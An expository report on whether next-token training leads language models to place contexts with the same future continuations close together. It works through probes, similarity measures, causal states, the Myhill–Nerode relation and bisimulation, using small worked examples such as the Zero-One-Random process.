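# Do language models place contexts with the same future close together?

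## The conjecture and the background it needs

A language model is a neural network that reads text and gives a probability to every piece of text that could come next. To do this, it turns the text it reads into vectors, which are long lists of numbers. Researchers want to know which texts end up with nearly the same vectors, and why.

The openings "Anna handed the keys to Ben, so the person with the keys is" and "Ben got the keys from Anna, so the person with the keys is" are worded differently, but they are likely to continue in much the same way, with "Ben", a full stop, and perhaps a story in which Ben can now open a door. A model might store the two openings as nearly the same vector, or as two quite different vectors that lead to the same prediction. Both arrangements would predict equally well.

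Two different passages of natural text rarely have exactly the same future, because a later sentence could always quote the opening word for word. But on a grid of two-way streets, the directions "north, east" and "east, north" lead to the same corner, so any route that can follow one can follow the other. Much of the research therefore uses routes, board games and small artificial sequences, where researchers can determine exactly which contexts have the same future.

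### From text to a prediction

Models read text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The tokens a model has read so far are its context, or history. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, start from the chain rule of probability: the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of each token given the ones before it. Training adjusts the network to make real text probable, which amounts to minimising the next-token cross-entropy loss:

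L = −Σₜ log p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ)

Every position adds a term to the loss, so a document of 1,000 tokens contains 999 contexts, each with one observed next token. A term is about 0.7 if the model gave the actual next token a probability of one half, and about 4.6 if it gave it one in a hundred. *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (Wang, 2026) uses the fact that this loss, averaged over all text, equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true next-token distribution and the model's, plus a constant that does not depend on the model. The divergence measures how much the two distributions differ and is zero only when they agree. The loss therefore measures the quality of predictions, and no term in it measures the distance between two contexts' vectors. If contexts with equal futures do end up close together, that is a by-product of learning to predict.

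Most language models are transformers. A transformer holds one vector for each position in the text at each layer of the network, and each layer adds something to the vector it receives. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, write the update as

h_ℓ = h_ℓ₋₁ + (attention update) + (feed-forward update)

The vector h_ℓ is the hidden state at layer ℓ, and the running sum is the residual stream. The feed-forward part works on one position at a time, so only attention moves information between positions. Attention weights the vectors at the current and earlier positions by relevance and adds a mixture of them to the vector at the current position.

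After the last layer L, the network rescales the vector to a standard size (layer normalisation, LN below) and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W_U, which yields one score, or logit, per token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns scores z into probabilities:

z = W_U · LN(h_L),  p(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ_w exp(z_w)

With three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Only the last-layer vector at the current position enters this formula. The vectors below it can hold information that the next token doesn't depend on.

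The choice of layer therefore matters a lot. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) compared the hidden states of paraphrases and found low similarity in the early layers and high similarity in the central ones. Sharing a meaning isn't quite the same as sharing a future, but the result suggests that any question about whether a model stores two contexts alike should specify the layer.

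A recurrent network, an older design than the transformer, computes its new state from only its previous state and the latest token, so it cannot recover information that its state has dropped. A transformer at position 50 can still access positions 1 to 49, so it can leave a detail out of the newest vector and fetch it later. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) point out that for a recurrent network to predict the next token as well as possible at every step, its state must contain everything about the past that bears on the entire future. They call this implication "much less obvious" for transformers, and hypothesize that the same information should be present at each position, across all of the layers taken together.

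### The conjecture and its parts

The conjecture is that next-token training arranges hidden states by what comes next, so that contexts with the same distribution over continuations end up near each other. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) defines a representation space in nearly the same way, as one in which "histories with similar future continuations are embedded nearby". This report treats the statement as a claim to test, because a definition cannot establish whether trained networks have such a space.

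The way language models are trained gives some reason to expect them to place contexts with the same future close together. *LLM-based Embeddings* (2026) describes each training example as pulling the context's vector toward the unembedding vector of the token that came next and pushing it away from those of the other tokens. Training therefore pulls the vectors of two contexts with the same typical next tokens toward the same unembedding vectors.

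The conjecture combines two claims. The first, separation, is that contexts with different futures get different hidden states. The second, merging, is that contexts with the same future get the same or nearby hidden states. A network that gave every context its own hidden state, far from all the others, would satisfy separation perfectly but fail merging.

"Future" can also mean two things. In the next-token version, two contexts are equivalent if they give the same probabilities for the next token. The full-future version requires the same probabilities for all continuations of every length. *LLM-based Embeddings* gives an intuition for the next-token version: two sentences with different meanings but the same last few words may both make "done" or "complete" likely to come next, and their final hidden states may then be close. The full-future version is closer to the idea in *Meaning Representations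 from Trajectories in Autoregressive Models* (2023), which treats a prompt's meaning as its distribution over continuations, so two prompts with equal distributions are indistinguishable to the model. Since it is impossible to enumerate all continuations, the method samples some from each prompt and compares how likely they are after both.

That makes four claims, each with its own evidence.

| Claim | What would count for it | What would count against it |
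|---|---|---|
| Next-token separation | Contexts with different next-token probabilities always get different hidden states. | Two contexts with different next-token probabilities share a hidden state. |
| Next-token merging | Contexts with the same next-token probabilities lie much closer than random pairs, even if their later futures differ. | Such contexts lie no closer than random pairs. |
| Full-future separation | Contexts that agree on the next token but differ later get different hidden states. | The network gives such contexts one hidden state. |
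| Full-future merging | Contexts with the same probabilities for every continuation lie much closer than random pairs, whatever their wording. | Differences of wording or route keep such contexts as far apart as random pairs. |

If "future" means the model's own prediction, the first claim is nearly automatic at the last layer, because the output is a function of the final vector and different outputs therefore require different vectors. The other three claims need more argument or evidence.

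The middle two claims also conflict with each other. Shai and colleagues give the example of a source that emits 0, then 1, then a coin flip, and repeats this forever. Someone who starts reading at a random point and sees "01" knows that a coin flip comes next. Someone who sees "10" can't tell whether the 0 was the coin flip or the fixed 0, but the next symbol is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. The symbol after that is always 0 following "01", but is 1 three times in four following "10". Next-token merging would therefore put the two contexts together, while full-future separation would keep them apart. One vector can't do both fully, though a transformer might do one at its last layer and the other at an earlier layer.

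### Measuring closeness

The Euclidean distance between two vectors h and g is the straight-line distance, ‖h − g‖, which is the square root of the summed squared differences between their coordinates. Their cosine similarity is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, (h · g) / (‖h‖ ‖g‖). It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Cosine similarity ignores length, which suits the last layer because normalisation removes most of the effect of length before the unembedding.

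Neither a Euclidean distance nor a cosine means much on its own. Euclidean distance has no natural unit. Multiplying every hidden state by ten makes every distance ten times larger without changing which contexts are neighbours. Cosine has a worse problem, as a small example shows.

Suppose contexts A and A′ share one future, and B and B′ share another. Their hidden states are A = (10, 1, 0), A′ = (10, 1, 0.2), B = (10, −1, 0) and B′ = (10, −1, −0.2). All four have the same large first coordinate, which carries no information about the context. Their mean is (10, 0, 0).

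| Pair | Euclidean distance | Raw cosine | Cosine after subtracting the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and A′ (same future) | 0.2 | 0.9998 | 0.98 |
| A and B (different futures) | 2.0 | 0.98 | −1.00 |

A and B look almost identical by raw cosine, at 0.98, although they are opposites in every respect that distinguishes the four contexts. After subtracting the mean, the two real neighbours are the pair with a cosine of 0.98. Subtracting the mean doesn't change Euclidean distance, which ranks the pairs correctly either way, but someone would still have to know that a distance of 2.0 is large for this set of points.

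In real models, hidden states from unrelated contexts can have cosines close to 1. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) found that the average cosine between randomly sampled words was almost 1 in the last layer of GPT-2. As the paper notes, if random pairs average 0.99, a pair at 0.95 is unusually far apart. Newer models show the same pattern. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) reports random-pair averages from 0.86 to 0.99 at the layers it singled out in 21 models, with Qwen3-8B at 0.99. The most extreme case comes from Mamba, a model with a recurrent-style state. In *Lost in State Space* (2026), its final states for ten sentences on topics like cats, pizza and quantum mechanics had a mean cosine of 0.9999. The mean fell to 0.453 when the study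 instead averaged the model's outputs over each sentence's tokens.

The usual remedy is to measure random pairs from the same layer and report the difference. Ethayarajh did this by subtracting the random-pair average from each similarity score. Zhong and colleagues also compare against random pairs. In an ordinary next-token model of street routes, they found that pairs of contexts that shared the token two steps ahead, but not the next one, had a cosine 0.005 lower than random pairs.

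One can also subtract the mean vector first. *IsoScore* (2021) shows that this can take the random-pair average from near 1 to near 0, whatever the shape of the cloud of points. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) checks whether a shared component dominates by dividing the length of the mean vector by the mean length of the vectors. A ratio near 1 suggests that one does, and the ratio for the four toy contexts is 0.995.

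Distances can still be misleading after the mean is subtracted. In Qwen3-8B and SmolLM3-3B, Holmström and colleagues found layers where two directions account for 98% of the variance. A simple classifier using only those two directions identified a text's language no better than chance, but one using all the remaining directions was right 96 to 99% of the time. A distance computed over the whole vector at such a layer mostly reflects those two directions, so it can make contexts look merged when the network keeps them distinct in the other directions.

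### What a linear probe can and cannot show

A classifier of that kind is a linear probe, the most common tool in this literature. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced it as a way to see what information is available at each layer of a network. Researchers collect hidden states for many contexts and label each one with a quantity of interest, such as the street corner a route has reached. Without changing the network, they then fit a single map, ŷ = Wh + b, to predict the label from the hidden state, and test it on held-out contexts.

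A successful probe is evidence that the model separates contexts with different values, since the probe can give different outputs for two hidden states only if those states differ. It is not evidence that the model places contexts with the same value close together. For example, a probe that reads the first coordinate correctly outputs 3 for both (3, 50) and (3, −50), although these vectors are 100 apart. The vector (4, 50) has a different value but is only 1 away from (3, 50). In general, the probe gives the same output for two hidden states whenever its linear map W sends their difference to zero. A probe for one number in a 512-dimensional hidden state therefore leaves 511 dimensions in which contexts with equal values can be arbitrarily far apart.

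Linear probes can succeed even on networks that have learned nothing. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, passed a hidden pair of numbers through a fixed scrambling step and then through a small network with random weights. Once the network was about 100 units wide, a linear probe recovered the pair almost perfectly, as well as it did from a trained network. They then ran the regression backwards to measure how much of the variation in the network's vectors the pair could explain linearly. It explained about 20% for wide random networks and 99% for a network trained with strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights. A high backward score would support merging, since it leaves little room for contexts with equal values to have different vectors. A low score would not rule merging out, because in this simulation equal pairs always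 produce equal vectors, and the random network scores low only because it bends the pairs onto a curved surface.

Researchers therefore often run the same probe on an untrained network and on the raw input. Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, did both for models of the board game Othello. In one simplified variant, where pieces never flip and a piece's colour follows from its square, probes read the board perfectly from an untrained network, and every attempt to change the trained model's predicted moves by editing the board in its hidden state failed. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) makes the general point that a probe can be highly accurate even if the model does not use what the probe reads. A probe's failure is also ambiguous because, as *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes, information can be present in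 a form that no linear map can extract.

Zhong and colleagues report both a probe and a similarity score for a next-token model of Manhattan taxi routes. The probe identified the current intersection with 92.6% accuracy, which is good evidence that the model distinguishes between intersections. Hidden states for different routes to the same intersection, with the same destination, had an average cosine of 0.693. That would be strong evidence that the model merges these routes if random pairs in that layer averaged 0.2, but no evidence if they averaged 0.7, and the results table doesn't give a random-pair average.

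## When two contexts have the same future

Two routes to the same Manhattan corner, with the same destination, have the same future if the way the driver got there has no influence on the rest of the trip. To make this exact for any kind of sequence, write P(w | u) for the probability that the context u continues with exactly the tokens w. Two contexts u and v can then match to different depths:

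Next-token equivalence: u ~₁ v if P(a | u) = P(a | v) for every token a

k-step equivalence: u ~ₖ v if P(w | u) = P(w | v) for every sequence w of k tokens

Full-future equivalence: u ~ v if u ~ₖ v for every k

(If a document ends, one can treat it as continuing with end-of-text tokens forever, so that it has continuations of every length.)

Contexts that match over k tokens also match over fewer, because the probability of a shorter continuation is the sum of the probabilities of the k-token continuations that begin with it. Raising k can therefore split a group of equivalent contexts but never join two groups. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, describe grouping all contexts by their probabilities for the next symbol, then subdividing the groups by the next two symbols, then the next three, and so on, with full-future equivalence as the limit.

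Telling two contexts apart can require a large k. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a variant of Connect-4 in which players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full, and a move is legal as long as its column has room. On a board with 1,000 rows, all positions with fewer than ten disks in each column allow the same sequences for the next 990 moves. If the players pick legal columns at random, two such positions with different column heights are k-step equivalent for every k up to 990, but they have different futures.

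The probabilities can come from the source that produced the data or from a trained model. Both group contexts the same way if the model predicts perfectly, but a model that is only nearly right can group them very differently. *Congruence-based Learning of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata* (Carrasco, Mayr and Yovine, 2024) gives an example in which a source writes the letter "a" over and over. The source stops with probability 0.6 when the number of letters so far is a triangular number (1, 3, 6, 10 and so on), and with probability 0.4 otherwise. A model that always gives stopping a probability of 0.5 is off by only 0.1 at each step. All contexts have the same future under the model's probabilities, but under the source's, the contexts with 1, 3, 6 and 10 letters all have different futures, because the distance to the next likely stopping point grows each time.

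### A source small enough to work out

The source in the earlier example, which keeps repeating 0, 1 and a fair coin flip, is called the Zero-One-Random process. It has three generator states, S₀, S₁ and S_R, in which it is about to emit the fixed 0, the fixed 1 and the random bit, respectively. An observer who starts reading at a random moment doesn't know which state the generator is in and can only assign a probability to each. These probabilities, η = (p₀, p₁, p_R), are the observer's belief state, which starts at (1/3, 1/3, 1/3).

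Shai and colleagues give the rule for updating a belief state after reading a token x:

η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (η T⁽ˣ⁾ **1**)

The entry of the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ in row i and column j is the probability that a source in state i emits x and moves to state j. Multiplying by **1**, a column of ones, adds up the entries, so the denominator is the probability of reading x. For the Zero-One-Random process, the rule comes to:

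after reading 0: η′ = (p_R/2, p₀, 0) / (p₀ + p_R/2)

after reading 1: η′ = (p_R/2, 0, p₁) / (p₁ + p_R/2)

A 0 is either the fixed 0, which leaves the source in S₁, or a coin flip, which leaves it in S₀. Starting from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), reading a 1 gives (1/6, 0, 1/3) divided by 1/2, which is (1/3, 0, 2/3). Then reading a 0 gives (1/3, 1/3, 0) divided by 2/3, which is (1/2, 1/2, 0), so the coin flip can't come next.

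The same arithmetic covers every context this source can produce:

| Context | Belief (S₀, S₁, S_R) | Next token 0 / 1 | Next two tokens 00 / 01 / 10 / 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/6, 1/3, 1/3, 1/6 |
| 0 | 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 1/3, 2/3 | 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| 1 | 1/3, 0, 2/3 | 2/3, 1/3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0 |
| 10 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 |
| 01, 001, 101, … | 0, 0, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 0, 1/2, 0 |
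| 11, 010, 011, … | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0 |
| 00, 100, 110, … | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1/2, 1/2 |

The empty context has the same next-token distribution as 01 and 10, but all three have different two-token futures.

The contexts 01 and 001 are equivalent over the full future. An observer is certain after either one that the coin flip comes next, and the context affects the probability of a continuation only through the belief state:

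P(w₁…wₖ | η) = η T⁽ʷ¹⁾ ⋯ T⁽ʷᵏ⁾ **1**

Sorting contexts by the next token gives five groups, and sorting by the next two tokens gives seven, one for each row of the table. Sorting by more tokens gives no new groups, because contexts in the same row have the same belief state and therefore the same future at every length.

### Why the whole future and not just the next token

A defect of next-token equivalence is that two equivalent contexts can stop being equivalent when the same token is added to both. For example, 01 and 10 are next-token equivalent, but adding a 0 to each gives 010, where the next token must be 0, and 100, where it must be 1.

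Full-future equivalence never breaks in this way. If u ~ v and the token a can follow them, then for every continuation w

P(w | ua) = P(aw | u) / P(a | u) = P(aw | v) / P(a | v) = P(w | va)

so ua ~ va.

Other relations also keep equivalent contexts equivalent when the same token is added to both, such as the relation in which every context is equivalent only to itself. Full-future equivalence is the coarsest such relation in which equivalent contexts also have the same next-token distribution, meaning that it groups together as many contexts as possible.

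To see why, let R be any relation with two properties: contexts that R relates have the same next-token distribution, and R still relates them after any token that can follow. Suppose R relates u and v, and take any continuation w = a₁a₂…aₖ. By the chain rule,

P(w | u) = P(a₁ | u) · P(a₂ | ua₁) ⋯ P(aₖ | ua₁…aₖ₋₁)

The first factor is the same for v, because u and v have the same next-token distribution. The second is the same because R also relates ua₁ and va₁, and the same argument applies to each later factor. If a factor is zero, it is zero for both contexts, so both products are zero. Every continuation therefore has the same probability after u as after v, which means u ~ v. So no relation with the two properties can group contexts that have different full futures.

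If a recurrent network predicts perfectly, any two contexts that give it the same hidden state have the same future. The network may still use many hidden states for one future, which is more than it needs.

### Allowed continuations in automata theory

The oldest version of the idea concerns formal languages, which are sets of strings, such as all correctly bracketed expressions. Marzouk (2020), in *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines*, states the Nerode relation for a language L:

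u ≡ v if, for every string z, uz is in L exactly when vz is in L

By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a machine with finitely many states can recognise L exactly when this relation has finitely many classes, and the smallest deterministic machine that does so has one state per class. The language of strings with an even number of a's has two classes. The language of correctly bracketed strings has infinitely many, because each number of unclosed brackets requires a different number of closing brackets.

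The relation depends on which continuations are allowed, not on how likely they are. In the Zero-One-Random process, the contexts 0 and 10 allow exactly the same continuations, since each rules out only S_R. But the next token is 0 with probability 1/3 after the one and 1/2 after the other. The Nerode relation merges them, so it divides the possible contexts into six classes where full-future equivalence has seven. (Impossible strings, such as 000, form a class of their own.)

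The softmax function gives every token a nonzero probability, so strictly speaking a language model allows every continuation after every context, and the Nerode relation puts all contexts in a single class. When Vafa and colleagues test trained models for Myhill–Nerode structure, they therefore count a token as allowed only if its probability is above a small threshold.

Carrasco and colleagues extend the relation to probabilities. Let M(u) be a model's next-token distribution after u, and choose any rule E for when two distributions count as equivalent. Then

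u ≡ v if, for every string w, M(uw) and M(vw) are equivalent under E

If E is exact equality, the result is full-future equivalence, at least where every token has nonzero probability. If E only requires the same tokens to have nonzero probability, the result is a relation on allowed continuations. E can also require only that the top five tokens be the same. Under any of these relations, two related contexts stay related when the same token is added to both.

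The strings w include some that cannot follow u. If w cannot follow u, the source has no probabilities for what comes after uw, although a network will still output some. This matters in practice when a filter, such as sampling only from the top k tokens, sets some probabilities to zero. *Analyzing constrained LLM through PDFA-learning* (2024) defines a version of the relation for that case.

Carrasco and colleagues also prove that testing fewer strings w gives a coarser relation. Comparing two contexts on a finite list of continuations can therefore show that their futures differ, but in general it can't show that their futures are the same.

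### Causal states, belief states and generator states

James Crutchfield and Karl Young brought the idea into physics in 1989 as a way to describe structure in chaotic and random processes. According to *Methods and Techniques of Complex Systems Science*, they took inspiration from automata theory. They called each class of contexts with the same full future a causal state.

Shalizi and Crutchfield later proved that these classes, the causal states, are sufficient, meaning that someone who knows only the causal state can predict futures of any length as well as someone who knows the whole past. Any other sufficient way of sorting pasts can only subdivide the causal states, apart from exceptions with total probability zero. Causal states are therefore also minimal, meaning that they have the lowest entropy (−Σ p log₂ p, the average number of bits needed to specify the state) of any sufficient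 summary. Only a relabelling of the causal states is a sufficient summary with the same entropy.

In the Zero-One-Random process, an observer who has read at least three tokens is always in one of three causal states, each a third of the time. Specifying which one takes log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. The observer could predict just as well by remembering the last three tokens, but these can be any of six equally likely strings, so storing them takes log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits. The extra bit is the result of the latest coin flip, which doesn't affect the future. A network that stored the last three tokens would keep 001 and 101 apart even though they have the same future. It would satisfy full-future separation but fail full-future merging.

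Causal states are minimal only for predicting the entire future. Shalizi and Crutchfield point out that if two causal states differ only in their predictions beyond the next L symbols, merging them gives a simpler summary that predicts the next L symbols equally well.

Their main theorems assume infinitely long pasts and a source whose statistics don't change over time. With an infinitely long past, an observer of the Zero-One-Random process always knows the phase of the cycle, which leaves only three causal states. A language model's contexts have a beginning, so the other four rows of the table also count. *What Is a Pattern in Statistical Mechanics?* (2026) distinguishes recurrent causal states, which a process keeps returning to, from transient ones, which it passes through only while an observer is still working out where the process is. Documents with beginnings and ends also break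 the assumption of unchanging statistics, but the definition of full-future equivalence and the argument that it is the coarsest relation of its kind don't need that assumption.

Causal states are easy to confuse with belief states or generator states. A generator state is a state of the source itself. After the context 10, the source is in either S₀ or S₁, but those two tokens don't determine which, so a network that has read only them can't reliably encode it. A belief state is a set of probabilities over generator states, and every context determines one. A causal state is a group of contexts with the same future.

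In the Zero-One-Random process, belief states and causal states happen to match one to one, with seven of each for three generator states, but this isn't true of every process. Suppose a source flips a fair coin at every step and moves to state H after heads and to state T after tails. An observer's belief state starts at (1/2, 1/2) and is either (1, 0) or (0, 1) after each flip, so there are three belief states. There is only one causal state, because the next flip is fair whatever has happened before. Contexts with the same future can therefore have different belief states if the generator's states differ in ways that don't affect its future output, although contexts with the same belief state always have the same future.

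Belief states therefore depend on which generator someone chooses to describe the data, whereas causal states depend only on the probabilities of the sequences. If a network trained on the coin flips stored the probabilities of H and T, a probe could read the belief state from it perfectly, but the network would still represent contexts with the same future differently.

"Belief state" also has a broader meaning. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for any function of the context that keeps everything needed to predict the future. The complete text of the context meets that definition. A model with a belief state in this sense must therefore represent contexts with different futures differently, but it need not represent contexts with the same future in the same way.

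### Predictions as coordinates

Littman, Sutton and Singh (2001), in *Predictive Representations of State*, describe a history by the probabilities of a few chosen future events, called tests, instead of by hidden states. In their setting, an agent acts in an environment, and a test is a sequence of actions and observations. Its value is the probability of seeing those observations if the agent takes those actions. Plain text has no actions, so a test is just a continuation.

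For the Zero-One-Random process, two tests are enough: the probability that the next token is 0, and the probability that the next two are 00. These determine the belief state, and with it the entire future:

p_R = 2P(00),  p₀ = P(0) − P(00),  p₁ = 1 − P(0) − P(00)

Context 01 has coordinates (1/2, 1/2), context 10 has (1/2, 0), and the empty context has (1/2, 1/6). In general, Littman, Sutton and Singh proved that a source with n generator states needs at most n tests, and that the probability of any other continuation is a weighted sum of the tests' probabilities.

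This version most resembles a hidden state, because it is a vector of numbers instead of a class label. Contexts with the same future have the same vector, but the distance between two different vectors depends on the choice of tests. If the test 10 replaces the test 00, the vector still determines the entire future, but the distance between the contexts 01 and 10 falls from 1/2 to 1/4, and the distance between the contexts 11 and 00 rises from 1 to about 1.12. So even two networks that stored only exact predictions could differ in which pairs of contexts they place close together.

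### Bisimulation

Two states of a system are bisimilar if they behave alike. *DeepMDP* (Gelada, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) gives the definition for reinforcement learning, where an agent takes actions, receives rewards and moves between states. An equivalence relation between states is a bisimulation if, for every action, any two equivalent states give the same reward and lead into each class of equivalent states with the same probability. In the paper's example, the video game Asteroids, the colours of the asteroids vary at random and don't affect play, so two screens that differ only in those colours are bisimilar.

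For contexts, the added token replaces the action, and the next-token distribution replaces the reward. The definition then becomes the two properties of the relation R above, so the largest bisimulation between contexts is full-future equivalence.

For generator states, bisimulation can be stricter than having the same future. Suppose state X emits "a" and then moves, with equal chances, to a state that always emits "b" or one that always emits "c". State Y emits "a" and then moves to a single state that emits "b" or "c" with equal chances. If the source then stops, both states produce "ab" half the time and "ac" half the time, so they have the same future. They are not bisimilar, because the state reached after "a" determines the next letter for X but not for Y. Two contexts with the same future are always bisimilar, because adding a token to a context gives exactly one new context.

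### Nearly the same future

Exact matches are rare in natural text because each of infinitely many possible continuations must have the same probability after both contexts, and small differences between contexts tend to affect later text. A writer who used British spelling on page one will probably use it on page ten, a name that appears once may come back at any time, and a later sentence could quote an earlier one. Exact matches exist mainly where the text that follows doesn't depend on the text before it. For example, developers often pack several unrelated documents into one training sequence, and all contexts that end with the marker between documents then have the same future.

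Even if more exact pairs existed, they would be very hard to recognise. Shalizi and Crutchfield assume in their theory that the exact probabilities of sequences of every length are known. But in a real corpus, most contexts of more than a few dozen words occur only once, with a single continuation. For natural text, it is therefore more useful to measure how different two futures are.

A common measure is the total variation distance between the two distributions over the next k tokens:

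TVₖ(u, v) = ½ Σ_w |P(w | u) − P(w | v)|

The total variation distance between two contexts' distributions over continuations is 0 if the distributions are the same and 1 if they have no continuation in common. For the contexts 01 and 10 in the Zero-One-Random process, the distance is 0 for continuations of one token, 3/4 for two tokens and 1 for three.

Total variation never falls as k grows, and it approaches 1 if the difference between the futures persists. For example, a source might flip coins forever, with a 50% chance of heads after one context and 51% after another. The total variation between these futures is 0.01 for one flip, about 0.68 for 10,000 flips and more than 0.99 for 100,000. Whether the two contexts have nearly the same future therefore depends on how many flips are compared.

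The Kullback–Leibler divergence, already familiar from the training loss, can also compare two contexts:

KLₖ(u ‖ v) = Σ_w P(w | u) log [P(w | u) / P(w | v)]

The KL divergence is the average extra loss, summed over k tokens, that a perfect predictor would incur if it mistook the context u for v. It isn't symmetric, and it is infinite if something that can follow u cannot follow v, as when u is 01 and v is 10, because 00 can follow 01 but not 10. A small divergence guarantees a small total variation (TV), because TV is at most √(KL/2) by Pinsker's inequality. A divergence of 0.02 therefore means a TV of at most 0.1.

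To avoid picking a single length k, one can add up the total variation over all lengths and give distant tokens less weight, using a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

D(u, v) = (1 − γ) (TV₁ + γ TV₂ + γ² TV₃ + …)

The distance between 01 and 10 is 0.44 if γ is 0.5 and 0.88 if γ is 0.9. At γ = 0, only the next token counts, and the distance is 0. For any γ above 0, the distance between two contexts is 0 only if they have the same full future.

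Bisimulation metrics use discounting too. Gelada and colleagues describe them as a response to the all-or-nothing nature of bisimulation, which treats two nearly identical states as if they had nothing in common. In the original form, the distance between two states combines the difference in their rewards with the distance between the states that follow, for whichever action makes the total largest. Adapted to contexts in a language model, it becomes

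d(u, v) = (1 − γ) TV₁(u, v) + γ maxₐ d(ua, va)

The maximum makes the bisimulation metric very sensitive to rare events. Suppose two contexts have the same future except after one next token, which has a probability of one in a million and leads to completely different futures. The discounted sum D is at most one in a million, but the bisimulation metric at γ = 0.9 is about 0.9. This matters for natural text, where two paraphrases may differ only in what would follow if someone asked for the exact wording. Such paraphrases are far apart under the bisimulation metric, even though D is close to zero.

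None of these distances sorts contexts cleanly into groups. Carrasco and colleagues explain that "closer than a threshold" is not transitive: with a threshold of 0.15, a probability of 0.4 matches 0.5, and 0.5 matches 0.6, but 0.4 doesn't match 0.6. A clustering method has to split such chains somewhere, and different splits give different clusters. Rounding probabilities into fixed bins does give consistent groups, but three equal bins would put 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 together while separating 0.33 from 0.34. In natural text, then, any test of the conjecture that relies on groups of "equivalent" contexts depends partly on how the researcher chose the boundaries. A test can avoid this by checking whether the distance between hidden states rises with the distance between futures.

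## What the training loss requires of the hidden state

The next-token loss scores one token at a time and never compares longer continuations. A network may still need information about the distant future to minimise this loss, because a difference between two contexts can affect a later token without affecting the next one. Two recipes, one for two people and one for six, may both start with "Preheat the oven to 180 degrees", but they will call for different amounts of flour.

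### The argument for a recurrent network

The argument that next-token training requires information about the whole future has three premises:

1. The network reaches the lowest possible loss, so its next-token probabilities are exactly right after every context that can occur.
2. If two contexts u and v have different futures, then some continuation w can follow both, and the next-token probabilities after uw and vw differ.
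3. The network computes each new hidden state from only the previous hidden state and the latest token.

Suppose u and v had the same hidden state. Reading w would then take the network to the same state from both, so it would make the same prediction after uw and vw. But the correct predictions differ, so at least one of the network's would be wrong, and its loss would be above the minimum. A network that reaches the minimum loss must therefore have different hidden states for contexts with different futures.

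The second premise follows from the chain rule, by the same reasoning used to show that full-future equivalence is the coarsest relation of its kind. If two contexts had the same next-token probabilities after every continuation that can follow both, their futures would be the same.

In *Blind Construction of Optimal Nonlinear Recursive Predictors for Discrete Sequences*, Shalizi and Shalizi state the result in terms of sufficiency. If a summary of the past is sufficient for predicting the next step, and its new value depends only on its old value and the new symbol, then it is sufficient for predicting the whole future. They credit the observation to Shalizi and Crutchfield. Shai and colleagues use it to explain why a model trained only to predict the next token would learn about later ones.

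In the Zero-One-Random process, merging next-token equivalent contexts can increase the loss on later tokens. A recurrent network could give the equivalent contexts 01 and 10 one hidden state without increasing its loss on the third token. If that token is 0, however, the fourth must be 0 after 010 and 1 after 100. The two cases are equally likely, so the network's best prediction gives each symbol a probability of one half. Its loss is then 0.69, while a perfect predictor's is zero. If the third token is 1, the fourth is always 0 after 011 and equally likely to be 0 or 1 after 101. The best shared prediction gives 0 a probability of 3/4, and its average loss is 0.22 higher than that of two separate predictions. Over all sequences, merging the two contexts adds 0.30 to the average loss on the fourth token.

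The argument depends heavily on the premise that the network has only its previous state to work with. *Recursive memory for prediction and generation* (Feng and Meng, 2026) shows how much memory this can require. Ten bits are enough to record how many of the last 1,000 bits were ones. But a state that holds only this count can't keep it up to date, because the next update must subtract the bit leaving the window. Feng and Meng study a source in which each bit is a noisy copy of the bit n steps earlier, and prove that tracking the count to a fixed accuracy takes memory proportional to n.

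The assumption that the loss is the lowest possible is an idealisation, and the conclusion is weaker without it. One bit is enough to tell two equally likely contexts apart, so merging them need not raise the loss by more than 0.69 nats in total over the entire future. If the pair matters in one document out of a thousand, and documents have 1,000 tokens, the average loss per token rises by less than a millionth of a nat, so training puts little pressure on the model to preserve the distinction.

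Feng and Meng's results on memory support the same conclusion. For a class of sources with two generator states, a model needs memory proportional to log(T/ε) bits to keep its total extra loss over T tokens below ε, but only to log(1/a) bits to keep its extra loss per token below a, however long the text is. Training minimises the average loss over tokens, so the second, easier requirement is the relevant one. A recurrent network with a low but imperfect loss can therefore give the same hidden state to contexts whose futures differ slightly.

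### Why the argument weakens for a transformer

A transformer doesn't satisfy the premise about recurrence. Attention at each layer reads vectors from the layer below, so no attention reads the last layer's output. The last-layer vector at a position therefore affects only the prediction at that position, and the loss requires only that it give the right next-token probabilities.

Vectors at lower layers affect later positions, but a later position can attend to every earlier position directly, and the lowest layer at each position holds that position's token. In a transformer, the counterpart of the recurrent state is the whole collection of vectors stored for all positions so far. The argument still implies that this collection must contain everything relevant to the future, but that is always true because the collection contains the entire text.

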